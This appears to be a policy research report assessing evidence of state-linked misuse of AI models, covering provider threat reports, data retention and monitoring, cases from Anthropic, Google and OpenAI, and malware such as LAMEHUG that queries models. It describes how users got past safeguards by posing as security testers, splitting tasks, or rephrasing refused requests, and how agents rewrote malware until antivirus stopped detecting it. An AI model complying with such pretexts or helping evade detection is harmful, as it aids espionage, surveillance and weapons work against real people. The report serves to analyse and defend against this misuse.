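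False identities make it easier for banned users to return. Google found Chinese state-linked hackers using tools that register accounts automatically, or combine accounts at several AI companies behind a single connection. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces these tools leave. Combining accounts also splits the evidence, because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of users who work with several models.

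Some requests look innocent individually. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists. These are ordinary office work, but together they showed a scheme to get around European export controls. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

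A provider has to compare requests over time to catch this kind of misuse, but some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI excludes these customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results and may store the text when needed to combat misuse or comply with the law. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that its existing checks assess each interaction separately.

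Anthropic has narrowed this gap for its strongest models. Starting with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule also applies when customers use these models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For all other Claude models, retention depends on the customer's agreement and settings. Almost all the misuse in the September report took place on those models.

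Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to the rule, and eligible customers can now get a temporary exemption. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the intended replacement. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. Any warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. OpenAI plans a similar system, Private Safety Processing, but its software would send a narrow warning to OpenAI without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

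Both designs should help when a thief uses a bank's key, since the bank will want to know. Anthropic's is weaker if the customer is the problem. A company that quietly resells access, for example, would receive the warnings about its own users, while OpenAI's design would at least alert OpenAI to such a customer. Neither design helps much with attribution. The text of their conversations exposed the Iranian propagandists, but both designs keep such text from the provider's investigators. Companies may therefore stop more misuse but learn less about who was behind it.

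### What outsiders can check

Companies publish some of the traces that users leave, such as web domains, server addresses and fake social media accounts. A security team can search its own logs for them. A match would support the company's account of an attack but would not show that the attackers used a particular model.

The same limit applies to independent reports of an attack. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic described the Russian group's attacks through hotel wifi, Microsoft published a report on the same method of theft. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the attacks happened, but only Anthropic's records can show what Claude contributed to them.

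Influence operations are easier to check because the content they produce is public. Anthropic linked to an archived post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, and says the post matches Claude's output word for word. Anyone can confirm that the post exists, but not that Claude wrote the same text.

Some outside evidence is less independent than it seems. All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the lead on a Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic and confirmed who was involved, so its agreement with Anthropic's findings is not independent confirmation. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories provides more independent evidence. It described a surveillance firm's products from a leaked brochure, and three years later Anthropic found an account building something very similar. Even so, investigators who know the brochure may be quicker to see its features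 in an ambiguous account.

Much of the evidence also consists of what users told the model, and they may exaggerate. OpenAI warned about this in its scam cases, where it could not verify the scammers' claims about their earnings. Officials who ask a chatbot to polish a progress report for their superiors have similar reasons to inflate their results.

Companies that report state misuse have a stake in what they report. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, and a related network that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres and wants people to trust its security. It also presents the campaign as a threat to "democratic AI", a term it uses for the kind of AI it builds. These interests don't make the findings false, and OpenAI did report that most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. But the posts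 and account data it describes deserve more weight than its view of their strategic importance.

Reporting dramatic cases of misuse makes a company look vigilant and supports the argument that powerful models are safer on its servers than on the open internet. Admissions that embarrass the company are therefore more credible. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had worked for a Chinese security bureau over many sessions without any intervention, and that it had written code to send biology requests around its own safeguards, and the company had little to gain from inventing either account.

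Outsiders have even less information about the newer privacy systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until OpenAI published its planned technical paper, nobody outside the company could check its central claim that the system can follow patterns across conversations without OpenAI staff reading them.

### The missing denominator

Nobody can estimate total misuse from the published cases without knowing what share of misuse companies detect. Google's May 2026 report, OpenAI's June 2026 report and Anthropic's case studies on hacking, influence, surveillance and weapons include neither that share nor the number of accounts that investigators reviewed. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers as well as state users. Such a total could rise because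 misuse grew, because OpenAI hired more investigators, or because it published a larger share of what they found.

Some published figures look like detection rates but measure something else. Anthropic compared which groups of conversations Clio and its older classifiers flagged as worrying, and found a correlation of 0.71. This shows that the company's two systems broadly agree, but they may well miss the same things. The figure of nine refusals out of ten in the Iranian case comes from a user Anthropic had already caught, so it gives no information about users the company hasn't caught.

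Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and this finding is similarly hard to interpret. The company points to the models' stronger safeguards, which may be the reason, but its report covers nine months and the models had been on its list for less than three of them. For part of that time, American export restrictions made them unavailable.

Companies have some reason to keep their detection rates secret, since a low rate would encourage state users and a high one might send them elsewhere. They would also have to run realistic tests to estimate the rate. But they already know how many accounts their investigators review, how many they ban, how many they link to a state, and how long the banned users had been active. Publishing yearly totals would reveal little to a foreign intelligence service, and readers could tell whether a change in the number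 of cases came from the users or from how widely the company searched.

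## What company reports have found about state users

Some of the published cases describe in detail what state users do with closed models, although the cases cannot show how much misuse there is. In early 2024, the known users mostly wanted help with routine tasks. By late 2025, at least one group was having a model carry out most of the steps of an attack.

### From routine help to running attacks

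In February 2024, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft announced they had cut off five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups looked up public information, translated technical papers, debugged code and wrote simple scripts. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and links to military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly because of the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked for experts on defence policy in Asia and drafted text for phishing emails. Microsoft had not seen the groups try any particularly new kind of attack, and OpenAI thought GPT-4 gave them little they could not get from existing tools.

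NTIA inferred from these cases that states might use closed models even when open ones were available. Within a year, Google had found government-backed users from at least 20 countries on Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI*. Groups in China and Iran used it most.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a much more ambitious use. Two months earlier, it had detected a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, look for weaknesses, write attack code, collect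 passwords and sort the stolen data.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The percentage describes how the group divided its labour but does not measure uplift, because skilled hackers could have done much of the same work themselves, only more slowly. Claude also slowed the operators by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

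Several security researchers were unconvinced by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, and others complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, so nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could look for signs of the campaign. Others doubted that Claude would have been so reliable for the attackers when it often failed ordinary users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

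The complaint about indicators was fair. LeCun's charge fits the case less well, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model. If the account is right, monitoring exposed the campaign but did not prevent the first break-ins.

Anthropic quickly corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The most useful response to the missing indicators came ten months later, when Anthropic included them for many of the cases in its September 2026 report. Anthropic also said in that report that GTG-1002's way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

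### A Russian espionage operation in detail

The September report's most detailed hacking case is GTG-20006, the Russian group that attacked people through hotel wifi. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for hackers that the American and British governments say are part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic does not say how confident it is in the attribution, but it does say that one operator was a Russian speaker who went by "JackPoterz" and whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage.

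More than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies, appeared in the group's plans, scouting or live attacks. Otto (2026) wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that the group may only have considered. The group is confirmed to have taken email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

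The model had a part in every stage:

| Stage | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Finding targets | Identified email and remote-access systems, and gathered public information for lists of people to phish |
| Preparing attacks | Registered web domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails |
| Getting in | Built and ran a platform that abused genuine sign-in pages to gain access to email accounts |
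| Moving through networks | Ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines, under an operator's direction |
| Taking data | Exported mailboxes and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material |
| Keeping access | Registered the hackers' own devices on victims' systems, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |

The last item matters most to defenders because attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing malware once a security company learns to recognise it. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools. If one did, the agents changed the code and retested it until no product detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it, but doesn't say how often the group did so in practice.

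People still chose the targets and adjusted the instructions that drove the automated work, but some tasks, such as renewing stolen access tokens, ran on a schedule without them. The group also spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system, and worked out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. That information may have been more valuable to a state at war than most of the email.

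The group used the hotel attacks to reach people indirectly. It broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi, sent guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to trick the guests into installing malware on their computers and phones. It then combined hotel records with the stolen data to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. Microsoft had described this method of theft in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

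Two companies with different kinds of records rarely describe the same state operation in public. The two accounts overlap only partly, because Anthropic links Microsoft's report to the hotel method but not to the email thefts, the WhatsApp account takeovers or the intrusion in North Africa. If GTG-20006 had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Microsoft could still have discovered the hotel attacks, but investigators might have thought a larger team was responsible.

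### State hackers on Gemini

Google's reports cover more groups in less depth. They identify many of them by labels that security firms already use, such as APT, for "advanced persistent threat", or UNC, for a group that analysts have yet to categorise. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report describes a range of fairly ordinary requests from the last months of 2025:

- APT42, from Iran, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the person to respond.
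- UNC2970, from North Korea, looked up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies, which helped it pose as a recruiter.
- APT31, from China, claimed to be a security researcher and had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific American targets.
- UNC795, also from China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, though the model refused to build tools that broke Google's rules.

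In two cases Google could connect such requests with later attacks. A group it had not attributed to any country searched for specific people's email addresses and credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The Chinese group Temp.HEX researched individuals in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign. The first connection is much stronger because the group attacked the same accounts it had researched. Neither case shows that the attack would have failed without Gemini, since someone could have found much of this information with a search engine, given enough time. Google concluded at the time that no state group had gained a breakthrough capability.

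By May, some groups were using models on a larger scale. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that attack code for them worked. The Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that managing such a large collection of attack code would be impractical without AI. China's APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network of relay devices, which probably helps to hide where attacks come from. A suspected Chinese group also used two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. Such tools can often work with different models, and Google did not name the model used in these attacks.

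Google's September report described more attempts at automation. One Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would observe a target, decide what to do and act. The group got no further than trying to build it, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), and Google disabled the group's accounts. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* describes another Chinese group, BASIN CASTLE, that used models for everything from researching targets to solving problems during a break-in. The Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל* reported that APT42 had moved from personas to developing attack infrastructure, and was trying to learn how software licensing systems worked to get around companies' defences. Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against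 real targets.

In November, Google announced that it had found a system, called exploit_agent, that could find and attack software flaws without a person directing each step. The system compares a program's code before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, and writes and runs an attack on sites that have not yet installed it. Google said this was its first such finding, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. It found the system on an exposed server, not through a Gemini account. A note in Russian showed whoever set up the system where to enter the keys for its models, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education sites. The note is weak evidence that the operator was Russian, and it does not show any link to the Russian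 government.

The November findings about states were less dramatic. One group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework. *Google威脅情報報告：首見AI助理毋須人類介入 自動開發出漏洞攻擊*, in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, reported that others were using models to turn stolen data into intelligence products. Agencies would otherwise give this work to linguists and analysts, and it can determine how much use a spy service gets from a large theft. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

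Anthropic found a similar effort to automate hacking, run from Changsha in central China, where at least two of the operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group's agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations. A separate set of 13 agents collected public military documents and other material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Anthropic calls this espionage but names no government client. The students may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a portfolio for job interviews.

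### Surveillance

State users employ closed models for surveillance as well as hacking. In surveillance, Claude often did work that would otherwise have required more staff. One Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used it to recruit informants with possible access to Uyghur units in Syria's new army. Other software had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude helped pick out people who were short of money or separated from their families, wrote to them in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. It also took the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. It declined some of the worst requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

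According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its subjects included Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Tibetan exiles, and its reports had a standard heading for anything officials could use as leverage against the person. Elsewhere in China, Claude refused to write a weekly report on potential troublemakers. The user then rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions or summoning them for questioning.

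In Iran, two linked security units used 16 accounts to work on tools that fed a shared case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman could include their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused when the units asked it outright to profile people, but often wrote the software.

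Mali's case is the most relevant to decisions about open models. A consultant in Bamako, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. The finished system ran on the agency's premises with local models, which were almost certainly open-weight. Anthropic banned the consultant, but that did not affect the system already in use. Tracking only Claude accounts would reveal one engineer's programming project, even if officials later used the system to look up thousands of people.

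### Weapons

Governments and UN panels have usually learned about foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public documents, but Anthropic could see some of the design work in one case as it happened. A cell in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement controls, used several instances of Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The cell test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, returned to Claude to ask why the rocket had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

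Two of the Chinese cases involved planning and paperwork as well as code. In one, a user whom Anthropic associated with a defence manufacturer had Claude write a specification for software to aim anti-torpedo weapons, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude reviewed each draft in the role of a hostile critic. In the other, a defence researcher built software for choosing which radars and missile sites to jam or suppress first. Midway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker.

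Another Iranian user compiled handbooks for targeting American warships in the region. The handbooks drew on photographs, satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, and listed American personnel named in photo captions. All of this information was already public, so the model contributed by collecting and organising it.

These cases differ in how close they came to a weapon. The rocket flew, the Taiwanese targets were in a simulation, and the anti-torpedo proposal still needed approval. A government would do better to record how far each project had progressed and what Claude had contributed at that point than to count all three as "AI-assisted weapons development," which would reveal little about the danger.

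### Operations that use several models

State users may use models from more than one company. Help Net Security reported that one Chinese espionage group used a program to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, which it had write attack scripts, draft phishing messages and fix errors.

A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how a closed-model account can reveal the use of open models elsewhere. The company banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT had refused, but the user later returned to edit status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". The status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

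The status reports described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad. It involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. The staff filed abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents and impersonated American officials. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics.

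Such activity can support the account of the tactics, but it can't show which models were used. The evidence for local models therefore comes from what an official wrote for other officials. Officials may exaggerate their results, but they have less reason to invent the software they used. The account is therefore good evidence that Chinese police used self-hosted models for influence work, though it reveals little about how much those models contributed. OpenAI learned of their use only because someone in the operation still preferred ChatGPT for editing.

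The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it may have had some effect, since the police had to plan the campaign by other means. The status reports do not show that the refusal caused the police to adopt local models, which they may already have been using.

Some military users also combine models. The researcher with the Taiwanese targets ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected it to the software that Claude had helped to write. Anthropic does not say why, but the researcher may have wanted to keep sensitive data on that network or to have a system that would keep working after a ban.

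Anthropic also saw, by accident, requests from state users who had not chosen Claude. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, partly to collect answers for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. The customer uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a police case system in China and from someone handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry.

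These users had chosen Chinese services and trusted them with very sensitive material. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their model weights, but the users reached the models through the companies' servers, so at least some state users of Chinese models don't take the trouble to run them privately. The sample is also skewed. DeepSeek, for example, selected requests from people who used certain programming tools, so Anthropic would have seen more engineers than propagandists.

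### Use, prevalence and uplift

Together, the reports establish that states use closed models for hacking, influence, surveillance and weapons work. The users are not all from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Besides the Malian case, Anthropic linked officials of the United Arab Emirates to an operation that ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The companies are usually clear about what the users did, but the evidence about whom they worked for varies a lot, as Anthropic's own judgements show:

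| Case | Who was behind it | Anthropic's stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A group sponsored by the Chinese state | High confidence |
| GTG-20006 | A group consistent with Midnight Blizzard | No level given |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low confidence |
| Iranian case-management system | Units associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies | High confidence |
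| Malian interception system | A consultant working with state intelligence | Likely |
| Fake influencers and UN testimony | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High confidence |

A threat assessment could safely cite all six cases as examples of how models are used in such work. To accuse a government, it would need to treat the Syrian case very differently from the Iranian one.

None of the reports establishes how common state misuse is. Anthropic's section on biology comes closest. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is more informative than a collection of striking cases because Anthropic examined a defined period and included harmless results. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could already associate with those institutions,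 and the company does not say how many of the 35 efforts were dangerous. Google's early count of 20 countries is limited in a different way, because it gives a country where one official tried the model the same weight as a country with hundreds of hackers using it.

Uplift, meaning how much more a user achieves with a model than without it, is even harder to measure. Anthropic looks at whether AI made an operation faster, larger or deeper, and its cases contain plausible signs of all three. The operator in the Syrian case could not have written those messages alone. But the company sees only people who used Claude and has to guess how they would have managed without it. If GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, it was already one of the most capable hacking groups in the world. In 2020 it broke into several US government departments through an update to SolarWinds software, years before language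 models could have helped much. Claude probably saved such a group time and staff, but it is much less clear that it let the group do anything it could not do before.

AI gave little help in some uses. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks and thousands of messages planning work on a dangerous strain of bird flu, but Anthropic's safeguards had confined the conversations to its weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In influence operations, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts reached tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch reached almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

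The companies can show that GTG-20006 used Claude to rebuild its malware, but not whether an open-weight model would have done the job nearly as well. That comparison is the most important missing evidence for decisions about open weights. The answer also changes with time. Anthropic's September cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, as Britain's AI Security Institute found, then by December 2026 a state could probably do much of the earlier hacking work with a model it had downloaded. People who investigate the victims' networks would have to find out whether any state has done so.

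## Evidence from breached networks and captured malware

When hackers break into a network, the victim's machines, the malware left on them and the cloud bill can all show signs that the hackers used an AI model. Investigators can examine this evidence without an AI company's help, so they can sometimes detect the use of an open-weight model that no provider was hosting, which company reports reveal only by luck.

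### Where a model leaves traces

To work out how intruders got into a network, what they did there and how to remove them, incident responders collect logs of sign-ins, commands and network connections, and any files the intruders left. If the intruders ran an AI agent from inside the network, its instructions may be among those files. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how an attacker directed a model. The attacker, whom Mandiant identified as a suspected criminal, broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a coding chatbot there with a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks. The chatbot then helped steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

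Malware analysts take a captured program apart or run it in a sealed test environment. A program that calls a model while it runs usually contains a prompt and an API key, and analysts can search for both. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne searched this way through a year of files on VirusTotal, a shared collection of suspicious software. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that most were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally leaked their keys. The search also found some previously unknown malware.

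The search for API keys looks for the key formats that commercial AI services use, so it will tend to miss malware that contacts a model on the hackers' own server. Searching for prompts could still catch such malware if the prompt is in the program and not on the server.

Cloud bills are useful evidence because large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive to rent. Some intruders use a victim's account to call hosted models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that this has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that charges in some of Mandiant's cases passed $100,000 in a day, and that the worst reached $1 million in total. Thieves resell this access through underground shops, so a victim's bill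 may combine many unrelated buyers' use.

Other intruders rent GPUs in the victim's name. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one who got in with an exposed access token, switched on the victim's AI services, rented machines and asked for a higher GPU limit. Cloud platforms normally log all of these actions. Mitchell does not link the intruder to any state.

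A bill is much more likely to expose thieves who run up large charges than spies who limit their use. If a GPU server cost $50 an hour, an invented but plausible price, running it all day would cost $1,200. That is about 1% of the largest daily thefts, and a big research university might not notice it.

Google found that software frameworks for running AI agents in attacks "trade stealth for velocity", as Help Net Security reported, and leave patterns in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. In November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these frameworks, ARTEX, since at least August against targets including governments and defence companies. A defender who recognises ARTEX knows which framework the attackers used, but not necessarily which model it was running.

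### UNC6508 and the model in the victims' cloud

UNC6508 is Google's label for a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. In September 2026, Google said it suspected the group of running an open-weight model inside cloud accounts that the hackers had broken into. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that the victims paid for the computing power and that the hackers' prompts never reached an outside AI company that might have been watching for misuse.

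Neither Ticong nor SiliconANGLE nor Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* names the model or gives the number of victims. Which model the hackers used matters for decisions about model release. If they ran a small model from 2024, restricting the next large one would not have stopped them. If they chose one of the newest models, that would suggest they needed something older models could not do. The three articles also do not describe what the hackers asked the model, so readers cannot judge from them whether it made the group more effective.

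The case depends on three separate judgements. The first is that somebody ran a model in the breached accounts, which investigators can establish fairly directly from the machines. The second is that UNC6508 was responsible. Google suspects the group, according to the coverage, which gives no level of confidence. The third is that the group serves the Chinese state. Google, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes the group's targeting as "aligned with the strategic interests of the People's Republic of China". That is an inference from the choice of victims and does not identify an agency.

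Gizmodo drops the word "suspected" and presents UNC6508's use of the model as something Google observed. An official who tallied cases from press coverage could easily record this one as confirmed. The suspicion does have some support. Google also says the group has been researching "how to set up and use AI tools, including using open models locally", and Ticong adds that it has targeted proprietary AI research. These interests make UNC6508 a plausible culprit, though many other hackers share them.

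No AI provider was involved, so the main chance of detecting the hackers was through the victim's own records. The cloud company could see the machines, but they appeared to belong to a legitimate customer. The victim controlled the account, so its staff could look for unfamiliar servers and GPU use, and might even recover prompts if the hackers had not deleted them. Running the model in the victim's account saved the hackers money on hardware, but it was far riskier than using their own computers because investigators could examine the model there.

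Ticong advises research institutions to trace any sudden GPU use, new cloud server or unexpected cost to an approved project and a known person. Ticong also recommends that, after a breach, they check for new scheduled jobs, changes to administrator accounts and unfamiliar email-forwarding rules. Tracing this activity is difficult at a university where dozens of groups rent GPUs and start new projects every month.

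UNC6508's earlier record suggests that victims often fail to notice intrusions, so they may well overlook a model too. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* dates the group's previous known campaign from September 2023 to November 2025, and some intrusions went undetected for over a year. The hackers repeatedly attacked REDCap, a system that hospitals and universities use to manage research data. In one case, they installed malware that collected passwords and survived software upgrades. They later took over an administrator's account and used ordinary email rules to forward selected messages to themselves.

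### LAMEHUG and the hosted Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, learned that someone was emailing government bodies in the name of a ministry official. The attachment looked like a PDF but contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. SSSCIP, the agency that oversees CERT-UA, said in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) that the attacks targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector.

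Most malware carries its commands ready-made, but LAMEHUG asked a model to write them. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) sets out how it worked:

1. The program contained fixed descriptions, in ordinary language, of what the hackers wanted done.
2. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the hosting service Hugging Face.
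3. It ran the commands that came back. They collected details of the computer and copied documents from the user's folders.
4. It sent the results to the hackers.

Google calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group described it as the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, confirms that the two names refer to one program, so they should be counted as one case.

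CERT-UA linked the activity to APT28 with moderate confidence. SSSCIP says Russia's special services control the group. Google Threat Intelligence Group and MITRE also named APT28, without giving a level of confidence. Google may have had its own evidence, but MITRE's entry relies on earlier reports, so it should not count as an independent attribution.

APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, was one of the five groups that OpenAI and Microsoft cut off in February 2024. Less than a year and a half later, it was apparently using Qwen, an open-weight model, through another company. The ban may have pushed the group to Qwen, or the group could equally have been trying whatever models were convenient. Nothing published shows that the ban led to the choice.

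Although Qwen's weights are open, LAMEHUG could leave records with a host because it sent every request to Hugging Face. Such a host can log each request's time, access token and network address. Because the malware ran on the victims' computers, the addresses would be theirs, so the logs could help show how many machines the hackers had infected but would be less helpful for identifying the hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the tokens were probably stolen, in which case the account details would lead to another victim.

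Defenders could also study the requests. Analysts at the software company Splunk intercepted the model's replies to LAMEHUG and reconstructed the commands it ran. Splunk's *Analytics Story* suggests watching for connections to Hugging Face's API, since few computers on an ordinary corporate network need to make them. That would work well in a ministry but badly in an AI laboratory. If APT28 had run Qwen on its own server, this check would have missed LAMEHUG, which would have contacted an unfamiliar address, as most malware does. Analysts could still have found the prompts in the program, but perhaps not the name of the model that answered them.

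LAMEHUG is weak evidence of uplift, because the model wrote routine Windows commands that any competent malware author could have written in a few minutes. Generating the commands afresh may help malware get past security products that look for known ones, but many models available in 2025, open or closed, could have done this. The case therefore provides good evidence of where APT28 was willing to get its AI, but very little about the marginal risk of releasing Qwen.

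### Malware that called Gemini

Google has described three malicious programs that sent requests to its closed model, Gemini. It found one of them, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. The program was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version was meant to do so every hour. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the developers had switched off the self-updating function in the samples it examined, and that the program could not yet compromise a device or network. Nobody has attributed PROMPTFLUX, though its file names resemble those that criminals use to trick the general public.

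HONESTCUE also used Gemini to generate code for the next stage of an attack, which it ran in the computer's memory. Google described the malware in a report covered by ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, but had not connected it to any campaign.

PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET, was more complete. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe, and the malware carries out the gesture. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that it was designed to perform many different tasks this way. The group's analysis covers what the malware can do, but not whether it infected real victims.

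| Case | Model | Who ran the model | How far it got | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, or PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | A hosting service | Used against Ukrainian government bodies | APT28, with moderate confidence |
| UNC6508's suspected deployment | An unnamed open-weight model | The hackers, on victims' cloud accounts | Used inside breached accounts | UNC6508, suspected |
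| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, closed | Google | In development | Unknown, perhaps criminals |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini, closed | Google | No known campaign | Unknown |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini, closed | Google | Working malware, victims unclear | Not named |

Of the five cases, the two with a suspected state user both involved open weights, and none of the Gemini programs had a suspected state user. Five cases are too few to show that states prefer open models for this purpose. State hackers have also used ordinary Gemini accounts extensively, though not by building Gemini into the malware.

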